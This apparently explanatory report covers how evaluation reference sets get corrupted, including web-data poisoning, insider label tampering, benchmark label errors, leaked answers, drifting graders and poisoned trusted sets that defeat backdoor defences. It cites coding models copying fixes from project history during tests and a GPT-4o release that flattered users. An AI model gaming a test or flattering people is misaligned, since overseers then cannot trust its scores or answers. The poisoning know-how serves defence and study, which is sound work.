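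## How does a reference dataset become compromised?

The email company can trace a fall in accuracy to bad reports only if its reference messages and their labels are sound. Someone may have altered the messages or labels, staff may have mislabelled messages from the start, or the filter may have trained on them. The filter's own verdicts can also influence which labels the company records as correct, and a correct label can become outdated. Researchers have shown how outsiders could tamper with data collected from the web, but the best-known study found no sign that anyone had done so. Audits have found many accidental mistakes in widely used test sets.

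### Tampering from outside

Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content from the original sites. LAION-400M, for example, lists the addresses and captions of about 400 million pictures. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider can change what users of such data receive.

In split-view poisoning, the attacker buys expired web domains. He can then put any picture at an address listed in the dataset, while the listed caption stays the same. In 2023, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60 a year. Older datasets are more exposed because more of their domains have expired. In PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010, expired domains had hosted 6.5% of the pictures.

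The team bought six expired domains per dataset and counted requests, without serving any pictures, to see whether anyone still downloaded the lists. In six months it recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. It then replaced 1,000 pictures in a local copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of trials.

The other method, frontrunning, exploits the timing of Wikipedia's public copies. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but a copy preserves whatever an article contained when it was copied. The copying program starts on the 1st and 20th of each month and works through the articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. Since about a third of corrections take more than an hour, a well-timed edit would often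 survive in the copy after volunteers had removed it from the live site. The NSA sheet's figure of 6.5% for English Wikipedia comes from this study. For other languages, the estimates ranged from about 1% to 25%. The team made no edits and expects Wikipedia's editing limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

The team also looked for real attacks by searching two datasets for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. It found one such domain, whose new owner was showing advertisements.

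Carlini and colleagues studied only training data. Their split-view method would also work on a test set published as a list of web addresses, but most test sets are small enough to distribute as files, and an operator who keeps a copy is exposed only when downloading it. Tampering with a test also requires changing a larger share of the data. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning a tiny fraction of a training set, such as 0.01%, which would be less than one of the email company's 2,000 reference messages. To hide a two-point fall in accuracy, the attacker would have to change the result on about 40 of them.

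A hypothetical version of frontrunning could affect the email company if it refreshed its reference dataset with mail that arrived on the first of each month. A spammer who learned the date could send a flood of crude spam that day. Staff would label the spam correctly, but it would make the test easier, and the filter would score better than it should.

Web data also change without an attacker. In 2018, 3.3 million pictures could be downloaded from Conceptual Captions, another list of captioned pictures. When Carlini and colleagues tried the same addresses in 2023, 2.9 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Website owners had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the others. Two companies that download the pictures on the same list in different years may therefore test their models on different pictures.

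### Insiders and compromised hosts

Carlini's team assumed that a dataset's maintainers are honest. An employee with access to the email company's answer key could do more damage with less effort. If the filter's accuracy fell from 97% to 95%, he could restore the old score by changing 40 labels to match the filter's output. He might do this to protect his bonus or because a spammer paid him. An intruder with the same access could do the same.

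The NSA and its partners advise organisations to protect data against insiders and intruders from the moment they acquire it. They also warn that third-party data may contain accidental or deliberate errors. Companies have little reason to publicise that an insider tampered with a test, so it is hard to know how often this happens.

Many operators get their test sets from a shared host. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an intruder accessed some of the company's internal datasets in July. It says the company found no evidence of tampering with the public datasets and models on its site. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that the company found no changes to databases from the machines it examined, and notes that such findings cover only what investigators looked at.

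### Answers that were wrong from the start

Honest mistakes are much better documented. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller examined ten widely used image, text and audio datasets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). OpenAI reported two audits of programming tests in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The research institute Epoch AI audited its own mathematics test and listed the corrections in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

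| Test | Auditor | How the auditor chose items | Share found faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten older test sets | Northcutt and colleagues | An algorithm flagged suspicious labels | At least 3.3% on average |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | 138 of 500 problems, which one model often failed | 59.4% of the 138, or 16% of the whole test |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | An automatic filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks | 27% or 34% of the whole test, depending on the reviewers |
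| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | An AI-assisted review, then a human one | 42% of the whole test |

To find suspicious labels, Northcutt and colleagues trained a classifier and had it estimate the probability of each possible label for items it had not trained on. They then calculated

margin = P(recorded label) − P(most likely other label)

If staff recorded a message as legitimate and the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.03 and "spam" 0.97, the margin is −0.94. The algorithm flagged items with low margins. The researchers showed each flagged item to five paid workers and counted its label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. Nobody checked the unflagged items, so the true error rates are probably higher.

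The rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of quick sketches. In ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, 2,916 of 50,000 labels were wrong. The workers agreed on a different label for only about half of these. For most of the rest, they could not reach a majority or thought that both suggested labels applied. The email company would have the same trouble with a newsletter that half its users want and half regard as junk. No label for such a message is correct, so replacing one with the other would not help.

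SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems taken from real faults in open-source software. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and automatic tests then check whether the change works. These tests are the answer key, and they can be wrong even if the original programmer's fix was right. OpenAI's model o3 attempted each problem 64 times. In the audit, at least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently.

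In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. One required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. Three experts had already examined each of 1,699 candidate problems to select the 500 in the test set. OpenAI chose problems to audit based on o3's failures, so the audit would tend to miss tests that are too lenient, because a model passes those. The figure of 16% for the whole test set is therefore a minimum.

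In the same announcement, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It later audited that test and withdrew its recommendation. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken. Five human engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review judged 249 broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit of the whole test that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable.

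The two audits disagree less than they appear to, because OpenAI also counts a task as broken if its tests are so weak that incomplete solutions pass. Such tasks are solvable, so the independent audit would not have counted them. The agents put them at 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers at 9.4%. Without them, OpenAI's estimates of the broken share fall to about 23% and 25%, close to the top of the independent estimate.

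FrontierMath consists of several hundred difficult mathematics problems, from undergraduate to research level. Epoch AI keeps most of them secret. A notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* says that by May 2026 an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 and removed 12. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical and says that every model scored higher on the corrected version, so many correct answers had probably been marked wrong under the old answer key. Keeping the problems secret makes it harder for models to train on them, but it also means that few outsiders can find the mistakes.

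These audits do not prove that newer tests are worse made than older ones, because the auditors chose items differently and used different definitions of a fault. Harder questions are also harder to check. Anyone can see that a handwritten 7 is mislabelled, but checking a FrontierMath answer can take a specialist hours. In the spam example, the company should expect more labelling mistakes among its 1,000 hard messages than among the original 2,000, so it should have more than one person label each hard message.

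### How leaked answers raise a score

Contamination raises a model's score because the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. Suppose a model would answer a share a of the questions correctly without help. A share c of the test has leaked into its training data, and it can recall the answer to a leaked question with probability r. If recall doesn't depend on how hard the question is, then

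measured accuracy = a + c × r × (1 − a)

Suppose a spam filter can correctly sort 90% of the 1,000 hard messages. If 200 of them have leaked and the filter recalls the right label for 80% of those, its measured accuracy rises to 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 91.6%, even though it sorts new mail no better than before.

Removing exact copies of the test messages from the training data can leave near-copies behind. Spammers send the same text to thousands of people with a different name or link in each copy, so a user's report can contain nearly the same message as the reference dataset. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) makes the same point about language models, whose training data may still contain paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic data based on the test questions after a developer has deleted the questions themselves.

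Testing can also cause a leak. The email company sends its 1,000 hard messages to a rented language model every week, and the provider might train on them if its terms allow it to train on customers' requests. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Simone Balloccu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research papers that had tested OpenAI's models, and estimated that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million items from 263 test sets to the company in the first year or so. A test is no longer secret once someone has sent it to the company whose model it measures, although the estimate does not show that OpenAI trained on these items.

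There is direct evidence that models have seen some of the answers to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had GPT-5 question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, to see whether they would reveal details they could know only from training. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given little more than the problem's ID. GPT-5 could see the correct fixes and might have given hints, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for hints.

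GPT-5.2 solved 31 faulty problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible because their tests required details missing from the descriptions. One required a parameter called "edit_only". In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter. It is more likely that the model had some memory of the original code than that it guessed correctly 31 times.

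Researchers can measure how much contamination has raised a score by writing a new test of the same difficulty and comparing the results. Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. Their new problems, called GSM1k, were written to match the old ones in style and difficulty. *CleanScore* (2026) reports that some families of models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while others did about equally well on both. If the new problems had been harder, all the models should have done worse, so training on the old problems, or on very similar material, better explains the drop.

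A cheaper approach is to reword the existing questions. *CleanScore* describes an experiment that compared models' accuracy on original questions and on paraphrases, using a clean model as the reference. When the test set had leaked into training, the models did 18.7 percentage points better on the originals. When they had trained only on the questions meant for training, the difference was close to zero (−1.2 points).

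*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) also compares original questions with paraphrases. It explains that comparing older models with newer ones would be misleading because newer models are both more likely to have seen a published test and more capable. When the same model answers both versions of a question, its general ability affects both answers equally. However, a model that has learned the solution as well as the wording can also answer the paraphrase from memory, so this method can underestimate contamination.

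An operator with access to log probabilities can also check whether a model trained on the file itself. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Yonatan Oren and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that relies on a test set's questions usually appearing in a fixed order. A model that has never seen the file should not assign that order a higher probability than a random one, so a model that does has probably trained on the file. The method cannot detect questions that leaked separately and in no particular order, as the spam filter's reference messages would if they entered its training data through user reports.

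Some models find the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, but the engineers in OpenAI's audit considered only 65.9% of them sound. Even if the model passed all of those and every task with weak tests, it must also have passed about 5% of the tasks despite overly strict tests or inadequate instructions. It may have copied or remembered some of these solutions, although the engineers may have judged some fair tasks too harshly.

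Keeping a test private would not have prevented a model from looking up the project's history. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five types of contamination and argues that a private test set addresses only one. The classification is tentative, because two outside reviewers who applied it to published documents agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance (a median agreement score of 0.21, where 1 is perfect). The protection a private test gives also depends on who has access to it. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and, as Epoch AI discloses, has exclusive access to part of it.

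### When the model changes the recorded answers

A hospital model might warn doctors that a patient is likely to die. If they give extra treatment and the patient survives, the recorded survival makes the warning look like a mistake. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would die under ordinary care. Doctors give all 100 extra treatment and save 20 of the 50. The records now show 30 deaths, so the warnings seem to have been right 30% of the time instead of 50%, even though the model flagged the same patients.

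Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated the consequences in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023). They used records of about 130,000 intensive-care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission, and the simulation changed some patients' outcomes as if doctors had acted on the warnings. They tried three situations:

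- The hospital retrained a model for predicting death on data collected while the model was in use. After one round of retraining, the model's specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, fell by 9% to 39%.
- The hospital built a new model for predicting death after it had already been using one for kidney injury. The new model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower.
- The hospital used both models at once. Each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

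The size of these losses depends on assumptions about how often doctors follow a warning and how well the treatment works, and a hospital rarely knows either in advance. But the mechanism is hard to dispute, because a useful warning is meant to change what happens next.

Feedback can also make a harmful model look accurate. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients who a model predicts will do badly, those patients may do badly because they were not treated, and the records then seem to confirm the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a model can harm a group of patients in this way and still be good at distinguishing high-risk from low-risk patients after deployment. Good accuracy on data collected during use is therefore not enough to show that the model is helping.

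A spam filter can produce the same illusion. Suppose it wrongly diverts 100 legitimate messages and users rescue ten of them. If the company records every unrescued message as spam, its answer key will agree with 90 of the filter's 100 mistakes. The original reference messages don't have this problem because staff read and labelled them. The company would introduce it by adding messages with labels inferred from users' behaviour to save money. To avoid it, the company could deliver a small random sample of mail to the inbox regardless of the filter's decision, and see what users do with it. A hospital can't do this so easily, because a patient could die if a warning were withheld at random.

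### Graders that change

The email company might use a second language model to mark each explanation from its rented language model as acceptable or not. The provider of the second model may update it too.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 stored explanations are good and 100 are bad. The old grader accepts 98% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, giving a score of 89.2%. An updated, stricter grader accepts 93% of the good ones and 4% of the bad ones, giving a score of 84.1%. The score has fallen by about five points even though the explanations are the same. The new grader is better at catching bad explanations but worse at recognising good ones, so the company could not tell which score is more useful without reading the explanations itself.

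The company might not know about the update. In the four-month study of log probabilities described earlier, Chauvin and colleagues found suspected changes on 29 of 189 endpoints. If anyone was using one of those endpoints as a grader, the grader might have changed from one month to the next.

Human graders can change their standards too. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) reports this "criteria drift" in a study of people setting up automatic grading for language models. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading the outputs led them to revise the criteria. At the email company, staff who have read 500 explanations may be stricter about vague ones than they were at the start.

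Even a computer program can mark the same answer differently at different times. OpenAI notes that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail because of the operating system or the version of the programming language, rather than a fault in the answer. In FrontierMath, a model submits its answer as a short program, and Epoch AI gives it 30 seconds to run on ordinary hardware of the year. A correct but slow program could fail on one computer and pass on a faster one.

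### Answer keys that go out of date

A label can go out of date even if users' tastes stay the same. Suppose a bank sends its notices from a particular domain, and the reference dataset contains one of them, correctly labelled as legitimate. The bank then changes its name and lets the old domain expire, and a criminal buys the domain. The same message from the same address is now almost certainly a fraud, so the label is now wrong.

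The same happens to questions about facts. Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi's *SituatedQA* (2021) found that about 16.5% of the questions in NQ-Open, a widely used set based on Google searches, had answers that depended on when or where someone asked them. *FreshLLMs* (2023), by Tu Vu and colleagues, introduced a test of 600 questions sorted by how quickly their answers change. Some answers never change, some change over several years, and others within a year. The team committed to keeping the answers up to date, so part of the answer key changes while the questions stay the same.

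Outdated labels accumulate even when few are added each year. If 3% of the company's labels went out of date each year, about 9% would be wrong after three years, or 175 of the 2,000. Most of these would probably concern shops, banks and newsletters, while the labels on old lottery scams would still be correct.

Operators can avoid this by tying each item to a fixed date. A SWE-bench problem gives the model the code as it stood before a particular repair, so later versions of the software don't change which repairs are correct. But the code gets older, and a test made of ten-year-old programs may be a poor measure of how a model handles current ones. The email company could likewise label each message by whether it was spam in the year it arrived. That label would stay correct, although a filter trained on this year's mail might reasonably classify the message differently.

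Ageing is also easy to overlook because nothing in the reference dataset changes. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, would change if an employee altered 40 labels, but not if 175 labels went out of date.

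## What does a compromised reference do to the comparison?

If some labels in its reference dataset are wrong, the email company can still compare two versions of its spam filter, but the result may mislead. Suppose a share η of the labels are wrong. The filter's measured accuracy, A′, is then

A′ = (1 − η) × A + η × m

Here A is the filter's accuracy on the messages with correct labels. On a mislabelled message, the scoring program gives credit only for a verdict that matches the wrong label, and m is the share of mislabelled messages on which the filter gives that verdict. If the company tests both versions with the same answer key, the measured change is

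ΔA′ = (1 − η) × ΔA + η × Δm

where Δ stands for the new value minus the old one. The damage therefore depends on whether m changes, and why.

### Wrong labels that the filter has not learned

Suppose staff accidentally mislabelled 50 of the 1,000 hard messages, so η is 5%. If m is the same for both versions, a two-point fall in A appears as a fall of 1.9 points. The wrong labels lower both scores by nearly the same amount, so most of the error cancels in the subtraction. The company slightly underestimates the decline but gets its direction right.

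In practice, m would probably change a little too. A spam filter has only two possible verdicts, so whenever it misjudges a mislabelled message, it matches the wrong label. If the mislabelled messages are no harder than the others, m equals 1 − A, and the measured change becomes

ΔA′ = (1 − 2η) × ΔA

The two-point fall now appears as 1.8 points, and the paired test's z statistic shrinks in the same proportion. In the earlier example, z would fall from 2.24 to about 2.01 with 5% of labels wrong, and to about 1.79 with 10% wrong, below the two-sided threshold of 1.96. To make up for the lost power, the company would need 23% more messages in the first case and 56% more in the second.

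The filter may score messages with no correct label, such as the disputed newsletter, close to 0.5. Each retraining can then push their verdicts either way, so m changes by chance. If 100 of the 1,000 messages are like this and retraining changes the verdict on half of them, the net effect on the score is typically about seven messages (√50), or 0.7 percentage points. These shifts average out over many weeks, but in any one week they can hide a small decline or look like one.

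### Wrong labels that the filter has learned

An attacker can raise m by getting the same false labels into both the answer key and the filter's training data. Suppose the company adds recent mail to its hard messages and, to save money, labels it from user reports. A spammer's accounts have marked his pill advertisements as legitimate, and 50 of the 1,000 messages are now those advertisements, labeled legitimate. The company also trains the filter on those reports, so the filter learns to let the advertisements through.

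The table compares this poisoned filter with a clean version. Both are right about 903 of the other 950 messages.

| | Clean filter | Poisoned filter |
|---|---|---|
| Other messages sorted correctly (of 950) | 903 | 903 |
| Advertisements blocked (of 50) | 48 | 0 |
| True accuracy | 95.1% | 90.3% |
| Advertisements counted as correct | 2 | 50 |
| Measured accuracy | 90.5% | 95.3% |

The measured scores rank the two filters in the wrong order. If the company discovers the spammer's accounts and restores the clean filter, measured accuracy falls by almost five points. A rule that rejects any update that lowers measured accuracy by more than two points would block the repair.

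The paired test would make the error more convincing. The two filters disagree on 48 messages, and the answer key marks the poisoned filter correct on all of them, so z is 48/√48, or 6.9. A high z makes chance an unlikely explanation for the difference, but it doesn't show that the answer key is correct. A larger dataset with the same proportion of false labels would produce an even higher z.

The company might not notice when the trouble began, either. Suppose its clean filter scored 95.1% with the correct labels. If the false labels and the poisoned training arrive in the same week, the score rises only to 95.3%. If the labels change first, the score drops to 90.5%, then recovers once the filter has learned to pass the advertisements. Staff may conclude that retraining solved the problem.

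The attacker can also use the false labels to hide other damage. Raising m from 5% to 100% on 50 of the 1,000 messages adds 4.75 points to the score, enough to cancel a five-point fall in accuracy on the other 950.

Even without an attacker, some models reproduce wrong labels more than others. Northcutt and colleagues found that on the mislabelled images in their test sets, larger image classifiers did better than smaller ones when scored against the original labels, but worse when scored against the corrected labels. Label mistakes tend to follow patterns, such as confusing a tiger with a cheetah, and larger models reproduce those patterns more closely.

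In the two test sets examined for this effect, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models. The team then increased the share of mislabelled images. On ImageNet, an increase of 6% was enough for ResNet-18, a small classifier, to beat the larger ResNet-50 when both were scored against the corrected labels. On CIFAR-10, an increase of 5% put VGG-11 ahead of VGG-19. A company whose reference labels contain more errors than these public tests could therefore choose the worse of two models.

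### Defences that rely on a trusted set

Many defences against poisoning need a trusted set, a small collection of examples that the operator believes are clean. *SCR* (2026), which presents a detector of poisoned training images, assumes that such a set is available and describes this assumption as common in earlier work. A few bad examples can do far more damage to a defence that learns from them than to an accuracy test, where wrong labels on 1% of the items can move the score by at most one percentage point.

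*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tests five defences, each with a clean trusted set and a contaminated one. The last column of the table gives the result without the defence or, for the two detectors, the result of guessing.

| Defence | Measure | Bad examples | Clean set | Contaminated set | No defence or guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector | Poisoned images found | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% |
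| MNTD | AUC for recognising backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.628 | 0.5 |
| Neural Cleanse | Attacks that still succeed | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% | 62.7% | 97.4% |
| I-BAU | Attacks that still succeed | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% | 81.8% | 97.4% |
| MW-Net | Accuracy after training on wrong labels | 20 of 100 | 91.2% | 81.8% | 70.0% |

Neural Cleanse and I-BAU both remove a backdoor by adding a trigger to some of the trusted images and training the model further, so that it unlearns the connection between the trigger and the attacker's chosen answer. If the trusted set also contains images the attacker has poisoned, the same training reinforces that connection. Zeng and colleagues attribute I-BAU's greater sensitivity to these poisoned images to the fact that it adds the trigger to fewer images, which leaves fewer to counteract the poisoned ones.

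The paper's abstract says that the defences deteriorate dramatically with less than 1% of poison in the trusted set. Strictly, only the result for I-BAU supports this. The trusted sets contained exactly 1% poison for the two detectors, 3% for Neural Cleanse and 20% for MW-Net, which was still much better than no defence. But an operator who collects 1,000 examples from the internet could easily include eight bad ones.

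Careful inspection may not prevent this. Zeng and colleagues asked 48 people from three data-labelling companies to look for poisoned images in sets of 1,000 photographs, a tenth of them poisoned. The inspectors missed about 8% of the poisoned images when the attacker had changed only the label, and about 11% when he had changed both label and picture. When he had changed only the picture, they missed more than 86%, compared with the 90% they would have missed by flagging a tenth of the images at random. The photographs were tiny, which may have made the changes harder to see. Staff at the email company would likewise notice a pill advertisement labelled as legitimate more easily than a planted phrase in an ordinary, correctly labelled message.

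In *GARD*, a more recent paper, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) found even greater sensitivity. They repair backdoored versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Their method distorts trusted images in the ways that most disturb the model's internal representation of them, and trains the model to represent each distorted image like the original. It also trains the model to match the original images with their labels.

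With 20,000 clean images, the repair cut the success rate of one attack, BadCLIP, to 0.8%. Adding one image that contained the attacker's trigger and carried the attacker's chosen label raised the rate to 19%. Two such images raised it to 69%, and 20 raised it to 99%. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 60% and 61% throughout, so an accuracy test would not have shown that the repair had failed.

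The bad image was only one in about 20,000, but it was one of just 21 in the attacker's chosen class, because the trusted set had 20 clean images for each of 1,000 classes. When the team instead removed all 20 clean images of that class and added no bad ones, the attack's success rate was only 0.03%. An operator who doubts some examples may therefore do better to leave them out. The evidence comes from one attack on one version of CLIP, so other repairs may be less fragile.

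A defence can limit the influence of any one trusted example by averaging over many. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) check whether a model handles a new input in the same way as the trusted ones. They make many small random changes to the model's parameters and record how its error on each input changes. If two inputs depend on the same internal mechanism, their errors should rise and fall together. The default score for a new input is its average correlation with all the trusted examples, and a low score is suspicious.

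Suppose an input with a backdoor trigger has a correlation of 0.1 with each of 100 clean trusted examples, while a normal input averages 0.5. If one trusted example contains the same trigger and has a correlation of 1 with the input, the average rises only to 0.109, and the input still looks suspicious. If 50 of the 100 contain the trigger, the average is 0.55, and the input looks normal. For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues average within each class and take the highest average, which gives a bad example more influence. In a class with ten trusted images, one bad image would raise the average from 0.10 to 0.19.

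### The ChatGPT study that tested only prime numbers

A comparison can also mislead when every answer in the key is correct. In July 2023, the first version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June releases of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple…* (Confino, 2023), a *Fortune* news report, gave GPT-4's accuracy as 98% in March and 2% in June. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse, and the figures seemed to confirm it.

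All 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "no" would have scored 0%, although neither can recognise a prime. The email company would make the same mistake if its reference dataset contained only spam. Lowering the filter's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 would then raise its score, even if it blocked far more legitimate mail.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), repeated the test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. Each was a product of two primes, neither below 30, so that the models could not use a shortcut such as checking the last digit. The March release of GPT-4 almost always called the numbers prime, while the June release almost always called them composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. The models often listed the divisors they needed to check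 but did not check them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and differed only in which answer they tended to guess.

Chen and colleagues revised the paper in August, adding 500 composite numbers chosen at random between 1,000 and 20,000. With these included, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% between March and June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. One of the paper's tables gives different figures for GPT-4 in June (49.6%) and GPT-3.5 in March (56.8%), but the directions of change are the same.

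The June figure fits the critique. GPT-4 called nearly every number composite, so it was right about almost all the composites and about 2% of the primes, which averages to 51%. The March figure of 84% also depends on the choice of numbers, because about two-thirds of the composites in that range are divisible by 2 or 5 and can be identified by their last digit. A program that called those numbers composite and all the rest prime would be right about nearly all the primes and 67% of the composites, or about 84% overall. GPT-4 may not have used that shortcut, but it would explain how the model could score 84% here and still fail on Narayanan and Kapoor's harder composites.

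The study's programming test shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, and sent the answers directly to the site's automatic judge. The share of GPT-4's answers that the judge accepted fell from 52% to 10%. The June release had started putting formatting marks around its code, which made the judge reject it. The revised paper also reports results with the extra text removed, and by that measure GPT-4 improved from 52% to 70%.

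With only 50 problems, the improvement is weak evidence of a real change (z is about 1.85 on an unpaired test), while the fall is much too large to be chance (z is about 4.5). The instructions asked for code only, and a company whose software ran GPT-4's answers directly would have found that most of them stopped working. But the company could not have concluded from this that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

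Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, what it can do, from its behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. They agree that GPT-4's behaviour changed and say such changes can break products built on it, but they dispute the conclusion that GPT-4 had lost an ability.

Some of the study's best evidence of change does not depend on an answer key. On 1,506 opinion-poll questions, GPT-4 gave an opinion 97.6% of the time in March and 22.1% in June. GPT-3.5 still answered nearly all of them, but 27% of its answers changed. Randomness cannot explain most of that change, because repeating the questions with the same release of GPT-3.5 changed only 2.8% of answers for the March release and 7.0% for the June release.

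### Which conclusions survive

Some comparisons made with a faulty reference are still useful. The table shows what the company can conclude if 50 of its 1,000 labels are wrong but both versions are tested on the same messages.

| Conclusion | The filter has not learned the wrong labels | The filter has learned the wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| The filter's verdicts have changed | Reliable | Reliable |
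| The filter has become better or worse | Usually right, but the change looks too small | Can be the reverse of the truth |
| The filter has a particular accuracy | 4.6 points too low in the example | 5 points too high in the example |
| One filter is better than another | Usually right unless they are close | Can be the reverse of the truth |

The first conclusion is reliable because the disagreement rate does not depend on the labels. In the pill example, the clean and poisoned filters disagree on 48 messages, however those messages are labeled.

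False labels can reverse the direction of the measured change if they fall on messages where the two versions disagree. In the earlier paired test, 50 messages went from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. If 11 of those 50 had false labels, the company would count 39 messages as having become wrong and 41 as having become right, and would see a slight improvement instead of a two-point decline. Eleven labels, 1.1% of the dataset, are enough because each one removes a correct answer from the old version's count and adds one to the new version's.

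Random mistakes are unlikely to be so one-sided. But labelling mistakes are often concentrated among difficult items, where two versions also tend to disagree. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this concentration with 66 image classifiers. A recent relabelling of ImageNet's validation images found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, the share was 61%. If the email company built its hard dataset from messages that its filters kept getting wrong, it might collect its own labelling mistakes.

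Model rankings can stay much the same even when many reference labels are wrong. Guo examined ImageNet-Hard, a public test of images that an earlier model could not classify, and found that 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. When he scored models on the ImageNet part of the test against the objects actually in the pictures, the best model's accuracy changed by 1.0 percentage point (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 2.2), and models in the top ten moved by up to two places. An operator could therefore use the original test to separate good models from poor ones, but not to choose between two near the top.

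### Baselines recorded too late

False labels do not affect stored outputs, but stored outputs are a bad reference if the model that produced them was already poisoned. Suppose the company first saves its filter's verdicts after the spammer has poisoned it. Next week's filter, still poisoned, gives the same 1,000 verdicts and passes. If the company then restores a clean version, the comparison shows 48 changed verdicts and raises an alarm. A frozen control model copied from the poisoned filter would lead to the same two errors.

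Customers who rent a language model face this problem whenever they begin to monitor it. A ChatGPT user who first recorded GPT-4o's answers on 26 April 2025, the day after OpenAI released a version that flattered users, would have stored flattery as normal behaviour. When OpenAI restored the earlier version, a comparison with those answers would have correctly shown a change, but the user would have been wrong to treat it as a fault.

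Some operators never had a clean version to record. Anyone who downloaded PoisonGPT and stored its answers on the first day would have a baseline that named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. Later tests would correctly show that this answer had not changed, so they would not reveal the poisoning.

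## How can a reference be checked, protected and repaired?

Cryptographic methods can show whether anyone has altered the email company's reference dataset since a given date, but not whether the labels were right on that date. People have to reread the messages to check the labels. The company also needs a plan for correcting past results when it finds a fault.

### Hashes, signatures and append-only records

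A file's hash changes if anyone alters even one label in it. With a hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, so if the answer key has the same hash this Monday as last Monday, its contents are the same.

A hash stored next to the file gives little protection against an insider, who can change 40 labels, calculate the new hash and replace the old one. A digital signature makes this harder. The company creates a private key that produces signatures and a linked public key that anyone can use to check them. An employee without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for the altered file.

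The information sheet that the NSA and its partners published in May 2025 recommends hashes, signatures and an append-only record together. For the spam filter's weekly test, the procedure could look like this:

1. Calculate a hash of every file that affects the result. These are the messages, the answer key, the scoring program, the run settings, the stored outputs and the frozen control model.
2. List the files and their hashes in a manifest, and sign it.
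3. Add the signed manifest to a record in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it.
4. Before each test, check the signature, recalculate the hashes and compare them with the manifest. If anything differs, stop.
5. To correct a label, store a new version beside the old one with the reason for the change, and have the person who made the change sign it.

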